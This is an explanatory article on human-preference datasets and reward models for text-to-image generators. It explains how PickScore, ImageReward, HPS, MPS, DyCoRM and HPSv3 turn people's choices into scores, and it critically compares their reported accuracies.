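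Wu and colleagues had ChatGPT remove the style words from each prompt and rewrite it as one sentence. They combined these prompts with human-written captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

The rewritten prompts are easier to judge, but users didn't write them, and ChatGPT sometimes removed more than style. One user asked for a *Star Wars* portrait of the actor Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, with a very sad and reluctant expression. ChatGPT's version keeps Jacen Solo and the sadness but leaves out Redford, so an annotator would have no reason to prefer an image that looks like him. Removing the request for a Renaissance oil painting from the other prompt resolves the contradiction but also discards something the user may have cared about.

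The second bias was that almost all the images in the earlier datasets came from Stable Diffusion and its variants. HPD v2's training set has images from four generators (two versions of Stable Diffusion, DALL·E 2 and CogView2) as well as COCO photographs. The test set adds images from five other generators, so researchers can check whether a reward model works on images unlike those it was trained on. Ten annotators ranked each group of images in the test set, and one annotator ranked each group in the training set.

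Including more generators makes the dataset broader but also creates many easy pairs. Some of the generators in HPD v2 were much weaker than others, and annotators agreed more often when the difference in quality was large. Wu and colleagues always paired images from different sources, so the dataset lacks the same-generator comparisons that best-of-n selection usually depends on.

### Real photographs and more votes per pair

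By 2025, HPD v2's generators were out of date, and Ma and colleagues thought its photographs were too poor to show what a very good image looks like. For HPDv3, they used HPD v2's prompts to make images with newer generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3, and added 57,759 high-quality photographs. A vision-language model described each photograph, and generators made images from the description, so annotators could compare a real photograph with generated versions of the same scene.

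Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to select these photographs from about 5 million images. The supplement to *HPSv3* explains that the existing open-source predictor strongly favoured oil paintings, so they trained a new one on 20,000 annotated images. They then kept the highest-scoring images in each of 12 categories. HPDv3's standard for a very good photograph therefore depends on the new predictor's scores. The photographs also have an advantage in the comparisons because each prompt is a description of the photograph itself.

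The third source was Midjourney, a commercial generator popular with artists. It shows users four images for each prompt, and Ma and colleagues collected 331,955 images from Discord along with the users' selections. As in HPD v1, the users knew what they wanted, but only one person judged each set.

For the other comparisons, Ma and colleagues used many more annotators. They first asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs. Each applicant then had to match the reference answer on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn at random from those 600. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair in the main dataset, and Ma and colleagues trained only on pairs with a confidence level above 95%. They also mention a 90% threshold for agreement between annotators.

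The confidence level differs from the share of annotators who chose the winner. In one example in the supplement, eight of nine annotators (89%) agreed, but the confidence is 0.98. Another example includes a response that took less than a second, although the average for that pair was 5.7 seconds. A careless response like this has less effect when a pair has many votes than in a dataset with one judgment per pair.

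This approach requires at least nine judgments per label, and the filter discards the pairs people disagree on most. Bradley–Terry training needs such pairs to keep the scores of similar images close, so a reward model trained only on near-unanimous pairs may be overconfident when comparing images of similar quality.

Only 652,000 of the 1.52 million pairs used to train HPSv3, Ma and colleagues' reward model, come from the newly annotated comparisons that had to pass the 95% threshold, so the filter has less influence on the model than their description might suggest. The rest are 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, 150,000 from Midjourney and 120,000 from ImageReward. A separate model selected the HPD v2 pairs, while the Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward pairs were sampled at random.

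### Votes from the Arena leaderboard

The largest of the six collections is the set of Arena votes used to train the reward model that Ban and colleagues described in October 2026. Arena was already collecting votes to rank generators. The training set includes votes on more than 100 generators, cast between 16 April 2025 and 7 June 2026. It has more than eight times as many votes as Pick-a-Pic's training set has comparisons.

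Like Pick-a-Pic, Arena has people judge images made from users' own prompts. It also adds new generators as developers release them, so its votes cover more recent images than a fixed dataset does. But visitors have less at stake than Midjourney users, who are choosing an image to keep or develop. Some may vote carelessly or type a prompt just to try the site.

Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts before training, but they do not explain how they identified either. They describe in detail a stricter filter that they used to choose 10,000 prompts for training generators, and did not apply to the votes. For this filter, they had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reject prompts that were too short, were not in fluent English, depended on an obscure name or asked for changes to an existing image.

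This makes the collection difficult for outsiders to evaluate. An overly lenient filter would leave random votes in the data, while an overly strict one could remove people with unusual taste, especially if it treated disagreement with the majority as carelessness. Other researchers would need the votes to check for either problem, but Ban and colleagues plan to release only about 1,000 training prompts.

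## How do PickScore, ImageReward and HPS turn choices into a score?

In 2023, HPS v1, ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 established a design in which developers train CLIP or BLIP further on people's choices. Later reward models mostly depart from this design.

Researchers still use these models both to train generators and to evaluate them. In *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching*, Luo (2026) trained the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to increase its average PickScore, which rose from 21.72 to 24.08. Luo checked the results with other measures, including ImageReward and HPS v2.1, a later release of HPS v2. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026) describes training the same generator on a mixture of PickScore, HPS v2.1 and CLIP similarity.

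### PickScore: one product and two scores

Kirstain and colleagues started from CLIP-H, a large open-source version of CLIP. For a prompt x and an image y, the score combines the vectors from CLIP's two encoders, E_text(x) and E_image(y):

s(x, y) = T · (E_text(x) · E_image(y)).

The product in brackets is an inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so this equals their cosine similarity. T is a number CLIP learned in its original training, about 100 in CLIP-H. Two images for the same prompt usually have very similar cosines, perhaps 0.216 and 0.209. Without T, the Bradley–Terry formula would turn that gap of 0.007 into a preference of 50.2%, which is almost even. With T at 100, the scores are 21.6 and 20.9.

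A softmax function then turns the two scores into predicted probabilities:

P₁ = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)), and P₂ = 1 − P₁.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(s₁) gives the Bradley–Terry formula, so the two models are the same. For scores of 21.6 and 20.9, P₁ is 0.668.

Kirstain and colleagues write the user's answer as a pair of target probabilities: [1, 0] if the user chose the first image, [0, 1] for the second and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the prediction is from the target:

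loss = p₁ · ln(p₁/P₁) + p₂ · ln(p₂/P₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the targets and a term with a target of 0 counts as 0.

| User's answer | Target | Loss when P₁ = 0.668 | Effect of training on the gap of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | [1, 0] | 0.40 | Widens it |
| Second image | [0, 1] | 1.10 | Narrows it, then reverses it |
| Tie | [0.5, 0.5] | 0.06 | Narrows it towards zero |

Training pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the difference between P₁ and its target. Here that difference is 0.332 if the user chose the first image, 0.668 if they chose the second and 0.168 for a tie. A surprising answer therefore changes the model more than an expected one. Ties train the model to give similar scores to images that a user found equally good.

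Kirstain and colleagues weighted each comparison in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears, so that heavily repeated prompts wouldn't dominate training. If one prompt has 100 comparisons and another has one, each of the 100 gets a hundredth of the single comparison's weight, so the two prompts have about the same total influence.

Training took 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons each and finished in less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. Those 512,000 comparisons amount to slightly less than one full pass through the training set. Kirstain and colleagues did not search for better training settings, but they checked accuracy on the validation set every 100 steps and kept the most accurate version.

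Pick-a-Pic also tests a loss closer to CLIP's original one, which trains the preferred image to score higher than both its direct rival and the images for every other prompt in the batch. This was expected to preserve more of CLIP's general abilities, but test accuracy was 65.2%, compared with 70.5% for the simpler loss. One possible reason is that CLIP can already tell a picture of a panda from one of a sneaker, so the extra comparisons draw training away from the small differences that decide users' choices.

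### Scoring predictions when users can declare a tie

Some of the comparisons used to test PickScore are ties. Kirstain and colleagues count the model's prediction as a tie when P₁ and P₂ differ by less than a threshold. In the example above, the difference is 0.336, so the first image would be the predicted winner with a threshold of 0.3, but the prediction would be a tie with a threshold of 0.4. They chose the best threshold for each model on the validation set and applied it to the test set.

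A prediction earns one point if it matches the user's answer, half a point if only one of the two is a tie, and nothing if the model predicts the wrong winner. Predicting a tie therefore always earns at least half a point. Predicting a winner has a higher expected score only if there is more than a 50% chance that the user chose that image.

This explains how a model with no useful information can score more than 50%. If it always predicts a tie, it earns a full point for each real tie and half a point for everything else. When a share r of the pairs are ties, its score is

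r + (1 − r)/2 = (1 + r)/2.

If 13.6% of the test pairs were ties, predicting a tie for every pair would score 56.8%, the figure Kirstain and colleagues report for random guessing. The LAION aesthetic predictor also scored 56.8%, as it would if its best threshold made every prediction a tie.

PickScore's 70.5% accuracy is therefore 13.7 percentage points above chance, rather than the 20.5 points it would be if chance were 50%. Human annotators who judged images for other people's prompts were slightly less accurate, at 68.0%. Three training runs with different random seeds gave almost identical results, so the small test set adds much more uncertainty than randomness in training.

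### ImageReward: reading the prompt and image together

Xu and colleagues built ImageReward on BLIP instead of CLIP. BLIP's cross-attention layers combine the prompt and the image before the network reduces them to a single vector. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then turns this vector into a score. The score isn't a cosine, so it has no fixed range. When Xu and colleagues compared six generators on prompts from real users, average scores ranged from −1.24 for the worst to 0.26 for the best.

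The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all pairs in a ranking. Suppose an annotator ranks three images A, B and C from best to worst, and the model scores them 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, which puts B and C in the wrong order.

| Pair | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| A over C | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| B over C | −0.3 | 0.85 |

Each image is in two of the pairs, and their effects on its score add up. Training pushes A up with a strength of 0.78 and C down with a strength of 1.00. The pair with A pushes B down and the pair with C pushes it up, for a net upward push of 0.22. One ranking can correct several scores at once. The loss has no term for images that share a place in the ranking, so ImageReward, unlike PickScore, doesn't learn from ties.

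Xu and colleagues found that the model quickly overfitted, learning the training rankings in ways that did not carry over to new prompts. To limit this, they froze some of BLIP's layers so that training could not change them. Accuracy was highest with 70% of the transformer layers frozen. They chose the learning rate and batch size by testing a range of values on a validation set.

They also tested how much the starting network and the amount of data mattered. For the CLIP version, they added a multilayer perceptron and trained it similarly.

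| Training prompts | Accuracy starting from CLIP | Accuracy starting from BLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | not tested | 63.07% |
| 2,000 | not tested | 63.18% |
| 4,000 | 61.87% | 64.71% |
| 8,000 | 62.98% | 65.14% |

BLIP did as well with 1,000 prompts as CLIP did with 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because BLIP's developers cleaned up its training captions and because its text encoder can draw on the image. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the two starting networks differ in both respects.

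Xu and colleagues also conclude that more data significantly improves accuracy, but eight times as many prompts added only about two points. The test set has 6,399 comparisons, which gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of at least 1.2 points, and probably more because the comparisons come from only 466 prompts. The difference in accuracy between training on 1,000 and 2,000 prompts is far too small to distinguish from chance.

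ImageReward's accuracy on its own test set is 65.14% (last row). BLIP's similarity score, without training on preferences, reached 57.76%.

### HPS v1 and v2: the CLIP recipe with other data

For HPS v1, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, on choices from Discord. Training raises the similarity between the prompt and the image the user chose and lowers it for the rejected images. The score is 100 times the cosine similarity between prompt and image. Wu and colleagues trained only the last 10 layers of the image encoder and the last 6 of the text encoder, in one pass through the 20,205 training examples.

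CLIP's usual training crops each image at random, which could remove the part that made a user choose or reject it. Wu and colleagues instead shrank the longer side of each image to 224 pixels and filled the remaining space with black. They found that keeping the original proportions helped.

On 5,000 other choices, HPS v1 gave the highest score to the image the user had chosen 43.5% of the time. Random guessing would be right 26.1% of the time, since most of these choices were between four images. CLIP ViT-L/14 without the extra training was right 32.9% of the time.

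HPS v2 is much closer to PickScore. Wu and colleagues started from the same CLIP-H network and used the same softmax and KL loss, although HPD v2 has no ties, so the target is always [1, 0] or [0, 1]. They also trained for 4,000 steps of 128 comparisons, with almost the same learning rate. Apart from the dataset, the main difference is that they trained only the last 20 of the image encoder's 32 layers and the last 11 of the text encoder's 24. A higher HPS v2 score is therefore not a fully independent check on a generator trained on PickScore, because both models may have inherited the same blind spots from CLIP-H.

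HPS v2 reached 83.3% accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, compared with 65.1% for CLIP-H before training. But Wu and colleagues used an automatic search to find the settings that gave the highest accuracy on this same test set. The 83.3% is therefore not a true held-out result, even though the model never trained on the test judgments.

The tuning may have added a few tenths of a point, but it can't explain most of the 18-point improvement over CLIP-H. When Wu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, most alternatives scored between 82.7% and 83.3%. Even a poorly chosen learning rate, less than a sixth of the final one, gave 81.8%.

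HPS v1 may have the same problem. Wu and colleagues tuned its settings with a similar search, and they split the whole dataset into 20,205 training choices and 5,000 test choices. Unless they set aside some of the training choices for the search, they must have used the test choices.

The experiments with frozen layers also suggest that HPS v2 gained more from changing how it represents images than from changing how it represents prompts. Accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, to 82.9%, with the whole text encoder frozen, but fell to 78.4% with the whole image encoder frozen. This fits the annotators' instructions, which usually put the look of an image ahead of its match with the prompt.

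### Why the four accuracy figures are not comparable

| Model | Starting network | Layers trained | Training data | Accuracy on own test set | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v1 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | Last 10 image, last 6 text | 20,205 choices from two to four images | 43.5% | 26.1% |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 30% of transformer layers | Rankings for about 8,000 prompts | 65.1% | 50% |
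| PickScore | CLIP-H | No freezing reported | 583,747 comparisons, with ties | 70.5% | 56.8% |
| HPS v2 | CLIP-H | Last 20 image, last 11 text | 645,090 comparisons | 83.3% | 50% |

Most of HPS v2's large apparent lead in accuracy over ImageReward comes from differences between their test sets. On ImageReward's test set, HPS v2 scores 65.7%, almost the same as ImageReward. HPS v2's own test set has many easy comparisons between strong and weak generators. Wu and colleagues report that its accuracy ranges from 51.5% to 98.8% across pairs of image sources. The highest figure is for Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE, a much weaker generator. For Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0, which are closer in quality, accuracy is 72.0%.

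At the low end of the range, HPS v2 does little better than chance when it compares images from VQGAN+CLIP with those from FuseDream or VQ-Diffusion. Its training set has no images from these three generators, but that alone doesn't explain the failures. The training set has none from GLIDE or LAFITE either, and HPS v2 gets 82.8% of the comparisons between those two right.

### What a product of two vectors leaves out

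PickScore and both versions of HPS compute the image's vector without using the prompt, so an image gets the same vector whether the prompt is "a red mug" or "a black mug". If the image encoder loses a detail, the score cannot reflect it, even if the prompt mentions it. The text encoder also compresses the whole prompt into one vector. In PickScore and HPS v2, each vector has 1,024 numbers.

Such encoders tend to represent a description as a collection of words and lose much of how the words relate to each other, so "a black mug with red liquid" and "a red mug with black liquid" get similar vectors. Su and colleagues gave the 2023 models the same tests as CLIP. Each image in these tests has one true and one false description, so random guessing scores 50%.

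| What is wrong in the false description | CLIP | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same things in a different arrangement | 55.4% | 54.6% | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Position of an object | 48.9% | 50.6% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Number of objects | 57.8% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Attributes swapped between objects | 71.9% | 64.9% | 67.0% | 83.9% |
| Something extra added | 89.9% | 81.6% | 91.9% | 96.1% |

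ImageReward doesn't rely on a product of separate vectors, and it does much better when the false description swaps attributes. But it is still close to chance in the first three rows, so the product can't be the only cause. Su and colleagues partly attribute the problem to the training data. Two images for the same prompt usually differ in style and visible flaws as well as content, so a model can predict many choices without identifying which object is on the left.

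The tests are a little unfair to reward models because they compare scores for two descriptions of one image. The models were trained only on comparisons between images for the same prompt, and these don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. This probably matters less when the two descriptions use nearly the same words, as in the hardest tests.

HPS v2's text encoder also accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so anything beyond that has no effect on the score. If a user describes the background at the end of a long prompt, HPS v2 may score images as if that description weren't there.

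The images also have to be small. HPS v2 shrinks each one to 224 pixels across and divides it into a 16-by-16 grid of patches. If the original image was 1,024 pixels square, each patch covers 64 by 64 of its pixels, which could contain the whole face of someone in the background. Only about 5% of the pixels remain after shrinking, so an extra finger or a misspelled sign may no longer be visible, even though people who judged the full-size image could have rejected it for that flaw. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how resolution affects preferences.

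All four models also give each image a single score, which doesn't show whether the image scored well for being attractive or for matching the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours a more attractive image than CLIP-H does, sometimes at the expense of what the prompt asked for, and Wu and colleagues found that HPS v1 also gives less weight than CLIP to matching the prompt. Wu and colleagues also observed that the generator CogView2 makes attractive images but follows prompts less well. On one standard set of prompts, its average HPS v2 score is 26.17, the same as that of another generator, Latent Diffusion, so a developer couldn't tell from the averages alone that CogView2's main weakness was in following prompts.

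## Can preference be split into separate qualities?

When a person picks one of two images, the dataset doesn't show why. The winner may have matched the prompt better, looked better or had fewer defects. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two images made from one prompt. The left one is more beautiful but gets the boats on the river wrong, while the right one fits the prompt. Someone making a poster might choose the left image, and someone illustrating a text might choose the right. The two people may agree completely about which image is prettier and which is more accurate, but in a dataset such as Pick-a-Pic their votes contradict each other, and Bradley–Terry training pulls the two images' scores together.

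A multi-dimensional reward model gives each quality its own score. To train one, researchers need people to judge the qualities separately.

### Marking what is wrong with an image

For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) collected the most detailed judgments of this kind. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic. Three annotators from a trained group of 27 examined each image.

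An annotator first clicked on anything in the image that was implausible, such as a hand with six fingers or a misspelled sign, or that didn't match the prompt. Each click covered a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. The annotator then clicked on the words in the prompt that were missing from the image or shown incorrectly. If the prompt was for a yellow cat and the image showed a black one, the annotator would mark both the cat and the word "yellow". If there was no cat, the annotator could mark only words in the prompt. Finally, the annotator rated the image from 1 to 5 on plausibility, alignment with the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

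Liang and colleagues averaged the ratings, combined the clicks into heatmaps and decided by majority vote which words were wrong. The three ratings were within one point of each other for about 85% of images. At least one annotator marked something implausible in 93% of the test images, although Liang and colleagues noticed that annotators marked faces and hands more than necessary.

They then trained a network to predict all of these annotations. It processes image patches and prompt tokens together, so the image and the prompt can each affect how the other is represented. One part of the network produces the heatmaps, another produces the ratings, and a third rewrites the prompt with a tag on each wrong word. The version that did better on some of the tasks puts the name of the required output, such as "implausibility heatmap", in front of the prompt, which lets the network compute different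 features for each task.

The table shows how closely each model's scores correlated with the annotators' average ratings on the test set. ResNet-50 is an image network that does not receive the prompt.

| Model | Plausibility | Aesthetics | Alignment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50, trained on RichHF-18K | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| CLIP, trained on RichHF-18K | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
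| Liang and colleagues' network | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

PickScore had almost no relation to plausibility. The test puts PickScore at a disadvantage because it compares images across prompts, which PickScore was not trained to do. This may also explain why PickScore seems to follow alignment more than beauty here, whereas Kirstain and colleagues had noticed it favouring attractive images even when they matched the prompt less closely.

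The network was much worse at finding mismatches than defects. It tagged only 34% of the words annotators had marked, and 61% of its tags were correct. Its heatmaps had a correlation of 0.56 with the annotators' for implausible regions and 0.21 for mismatched ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that the mismatch labels are noisier because it is unclear where to click when an object is missing.

Separate scores let a developer work on one fault at a time. Liang and colleagues had Muse, a generator of a different type from those in their dataset, make eight images for each of 12,564 prompts. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest predicted plausibility if it scored above 0.8, then trained Muse further on the kept images. Six people compared the old and new versions on 100 prompts without knowing which was which. They judged the new version more plausible in 52% of comparisons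 and less plausible in 17%. They did not judge beauty or alignment, so the study can't show whether either got worse. A developer can also use the heatmaps to have Muse redraw only the regions marked as faulty, but Liang and colleagues support this only with examples.

### One model for several qualities

Zhang and colleagues, at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, built a much larger dataset, with 918,315 pairs of images from nine generators. Three annotators rated both images in each pair from 1 to 5 for aesthetics, detail quality, alignment and overall quality. Detail quality covers textures as well as defects such as distorted hands. The researchers then converted the ratings into a win, a loss or a tie on each quality. In a fifth of the pairs, both images came from the same generator, as they often do in best-of-n selection.

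The reward model trained on these judgments, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS), starts from CLIP-H like PickScore, but it also takes a condition, which is a list of words describing one quality. The list for aesthetics is "light, color, clarity, tone, style, ambiance, artistry". MPS computes how relevant each word of the prompt is to the words on the list and masks the words that fall below a threshold. The mask changes the weights that cross-attention gives to the words of the prompt:

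weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M).

Here QKᵀ/√d measures how well each patch matches each prompt word, and M is 0 for a relevant word and −∞ for a masked one. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a masked word gets no weight. For example, if a patch has match values of 2 for "alpaca", 1 for "pink" and 1 for "bright" (invented numbers), the weights without a mask are 58%, 21% and 21%. If the aesthetics condition masks "alpaca", they become 0%, 50% and 50%.

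The score is the inner product of the resulting vector and CLIP's vector for the whole prompt, multiplied by a learned number. The prompt vector is not masked, because a short prompt may contain no relevant words. Training uses PickScore's loss, summed over the four conditions.

The table gives pairwise accuracy on 10,000 test pairs.

| Model | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
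| CLIP | 63.7% | 68.1% | 82.7% | 61.7% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 62.9% | 82.9% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| PickScore's design, trained on the new data | 70.7% | 71.1% | 70.8% | 57.5% |
| The same with cross-attention | 74.1% | 71.8% | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| The same with cross-attention and the mask (MPS) | 74.2% | 83.9% | 83.9% | 85.2% |
| A separate MPS for each quality | 73.5% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 76.8% |

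The models without the mask give an image the same score whichever quality is being judged, so they could hardly do well on detail, where the mask seems to add 26 points. The models in the last row are a fairer comparison because they also learned from labels for each quality. MPS beats them by only 0.7 points on overall preference, but by 3 to 8 points on the three separate qualities, which suggests that learning the qualities together helps.

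CLIP and the LAION predictor, without training on this dataset, each come within about a point of MPS on the quality they were built to measure. MPS therefore improves most on detail, where no older model that Zhang and colleagues tested exceeded 62.1%. Their figures for HPS v1 and HPS v2 may contain a copying error, since the two models' accuracies match to within 0.01 points on all four qualities.

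### Do people judge the qualities separately?

In both datasets, the same person gave all four ratings, so their overall impression could have influenced every one (the halo effect). If this effect alone determined the ratings, the four sets of labels would be almost identical.

Zhang and colleagues' results rule that out. The LAION predictor matches 82.9% of the aesthetics labels but only 62.9% of the overall labels. It gives each image the same score in both tests, so the two sets of labels must differ on at least 20% of pairs, as long as ties don't distort the figures. By the same reasoning, the alignment and overall labels differ on at least 19% of pairs, based on CLIP's results, and the aesthetics and detail labels differ on at least 22%, based on the LAION predictor's, whereas unrelated labels would differ on about half.

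Liang and colleagues' results also suggest that annotators used different information for different ratings. Without seeing the prompt, ResNet-50 predicted plausibility ratings fairly well but alignment ratings very poorly.

The true overlap could still be large. Zhang and colleagues argue that some of the qualities are only weakly correlated, but they infer this from how well models trained on one quality predict another. Neither team reports the correlations between the annotators' ratings. Even those correlations would be hard to interpret, since most of Zhang and colleagues' pairs come from two different generators, and a better generator may well be better on every quality. Having different people rate each quality would help separate a halo effect from a real correlation.

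### Combining the qualities with weights

A developer who wants to keep the best of several images still needs a single number. *VisionReward* (2024), by a group that includes several of the ImageReward researchers, proposes a weighted sum. A vision-language model answers yes/no questions about an image, and the score is

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ,

where each a is an answer and each w is a weight learned from people's preferences. The example below has invented questions and weights, and counts yes as 1 and no as 0.

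| Question | Weight | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the image show everything in the prompt? | 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Is the lighting attractive? | 0.8 | Yes | No |
| Is the composition balanced? | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Are all bodies and objects free of distortion? | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The gap is 0.1, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people will prefer B about 52% of the time. The last question makes no difference because both images get the same answer.

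This lets a developer see why B won. But a simple sum lets good lighting and composition make up for almost any fault, and a yes/no answer treats a slightly bent finger and a missing arm alike. Overlapping questions also make the weights harder to interpret. If images with attractive lighting almost always have balanced composition, people's choices can determine the sum of those two weights but not each weight separately.

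The weights also depend on whose choices they come from. If the first weight fell from 1.5 to 0.7, B would score 1.9, and the formula would predict that people prefer A 67% of the time, even though none of the answers changed. Wu and colleagues told the HPD v2 annotators to prioritize an image's appearance over its match with the prompt, so weights learned from those annotators' choices would probably suit an illustrator poorly.

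MPS has no explicit weights, but its overall score also reflects a particular trade-off between qualities, which does not seem to transfer well between datasets. MPS slightly outperforms HPS v2 on HPD v2's test set, but on Pick-a-Pic, *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 63.1% for MPS and 70.5% for PickScore. The raters' different priorities may be only part of the reason, because the prompts and images also differ between the datasets.

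### Stating the criterion when scoring

A reward model can take the user's criterion as an input instead of learning fixed weights. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three of the paper's authors, all doctoral students, wrote criteria in ordinary sentences and judged which of two outputs was better on each one. They discarded 23% of the examples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because their judgments differed.

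Jin and colleagues also trained two reward models. One scores each output and learns with the Bradley–Terry loss. The other writes out its reasoning before choosing the better output. The training data included 69,000 comparisons with criteria that GPT-4o had written to favour one of the two outputs.

On image generation, HPS v2 came first among all the models tested, although it wasn't trained to follow criteria. With ties allowed, it scored 63.9%, the reasoning model 61.7% and the Bradley–Terry model 58.4%. Judging by the percentages, the test had 509 comparisons, too few to tell which of the top two is better. Some of the test images also come from HPD v2, so HPS v2 may have seen them in training. Still, the result suggests that the image that is better overall is often preferred, whatever the criterion.

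The data with criteria did not help on images either. Without it, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.1%. Across all nine tasks, however, the data raised average accuracy from 58.7% to 65.4%, with the largest gains on tasks with text output.

Qian and colleagues chose harder cases. For each pair of images, one annotator proposed five criteria, and others edited the list until three in a row made no changes. For a photograph of a rusty bicycle, the criteria included whether the moss and cracks on the fence looked natural and whether the distant buildings were suitably blurred. Annotators then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The dataset has 23,378 pairs and 94,572 criteria.

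The reward model DyCoRM is a vision-language model trained in two stages. It first learns to write the criteria for a prompt and two images, and then to predict which image is better on a given criterion. It takes both images together as input and outputs one number for the comparison.

The test set has 822 pairs, and in about 35% of cases the preferred image depends on the criterion. The table shows accuracy for DyCoRM and some of the 16 models Qian and colleagues compared it with.

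| Model | One criterion | Several criteria | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyCoRM | 69.7% | 66.2% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5 | 58.8% | 57.6% | 65.5% |
| HPSv3 | 51.1% | 48.8% | 73.2% |
| HPS v2 | 50.8% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| MPS | 50.5% | 48.2% | 71.2% |

The comparison puts the older reward models at a disadvantage. Qian and colleagues gave them the criterion by adding it to the end of the prompt. The prompts seem to average about 67 words, and HPS v2's text encoder reads only the first 77 tokens, so HPS v2 may often have received little or none of the criterion. MPS has a separate input for conditions, but adding the criterion to the prompt does not use it.

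The figures also need checking. In the single-criterion test, 15 of the 16 other models are exactly 1.3 points more accurate when image A is better than when image B is, which is extremely unlikely for independent measurements. For DyCoRM's overall preferences, Qian and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.772. With an accuracy of 79.1%, that kappa would require chance agreement of about 8%, but with three possible answers it should be around a third or more.

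DyCoRM was also tested as a way to choose images. For each of 100 prompts, DyCoRM and three other reward models picked from the same candidates, and five expert annotators ranked the picks. The annotators preferred DyCoRM's picks, especially when they had to judge by a stated criterion.

### Does splitting predict overall preference better?

Splitting has so far added very little accuracy on overall preference. The mask in MPS raised accuracy from 74.11% to 74.24%, or 13 more correct pairs out of 10,000. Most of the improvement over PickScore's design came from cross-attention, which doesn't require separate qualities. The full DyCoRM model reached 79.1% overall accuracy, compared with 78.5% without the stage that teaches it to write criteria and 78.1% without training on several criteria at once. These differences are about five and eight pairs out of 822, and could easily be due to chance.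 Qian and colleagues did not report a version trained only on overall preferences, so the full effect of the criteria could be larger.

MPS is also less accurate on overall preference (74%) than on any of the three separate qualities (84% to 85%). If everyone combined these qualities in the same way, a model this accurate on each one should probably do better on overall preference. The overall labels may be noisier, or they may depend on something the three qualities leave out. People may also weigh the qualities differently, in which case measuring each one more accurately would not be enough to predict which image a particular person will choose.

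## What changes when a vision-language model does the scoring?

PickScore and HPS v2 reduce the prompt and the image to one vector each before comparing them, while a vision-language model processes the two together. Developers use vision-language models as scorers in three ways. They can replace the model's text output with a number and train it on people's choices, as the older reward models were trained. They can train it to write out its reasoning before it chooses an image. Or they can ask a general model, such as GPT-5 or Gemini, which image is better, without training it further.

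### HPSv3: a score with a spread

Ma and colleagues built HPSv3 on Qwen2-VL-7B, a vision-language model with about 7 billion parameters. The model processes the image and prompt, and a multilayer perceptron turns the resulting features into a score. HPSv3 takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, up to four times as many pixels as HPS v2 takes. Ma and colleagues trained the whole network on 48 graphics processors, compared with eight for PickScore.

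They also changed the score itself, because some labels in any preference dataset are mistaken or doubtful. HPSv3 produces two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a spread σ, which describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution of possible scores. The predicted preference averages the Bradley–Terry formula over all these possible scores:

P(A preferred to B) = ∬ sigmoid(rA − rB) · N(rA | μA, σA) · N(rB | μB, σB) drA drB,

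where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and each N gives the probability density of a possible score r. If both spreads are zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula.

Suppose A's mean is 2 points higher than B's. The table shows what happens as the spreads grow, treating σ as a standard deviation.

| Spread of each score | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
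|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.20 | 1.69 |
| 2 | 73% | 0.32 | 1.29 |

A wide spread raises the loss slightly when the label matches the prediction and lowers it a lot when it doesn't. Training therefore widens the spread for images whose labels are hard to predict, which reduces the effect of a mistaken label on the means. In this example, the effect is less than half as large with a spread of 2 as with no spread.

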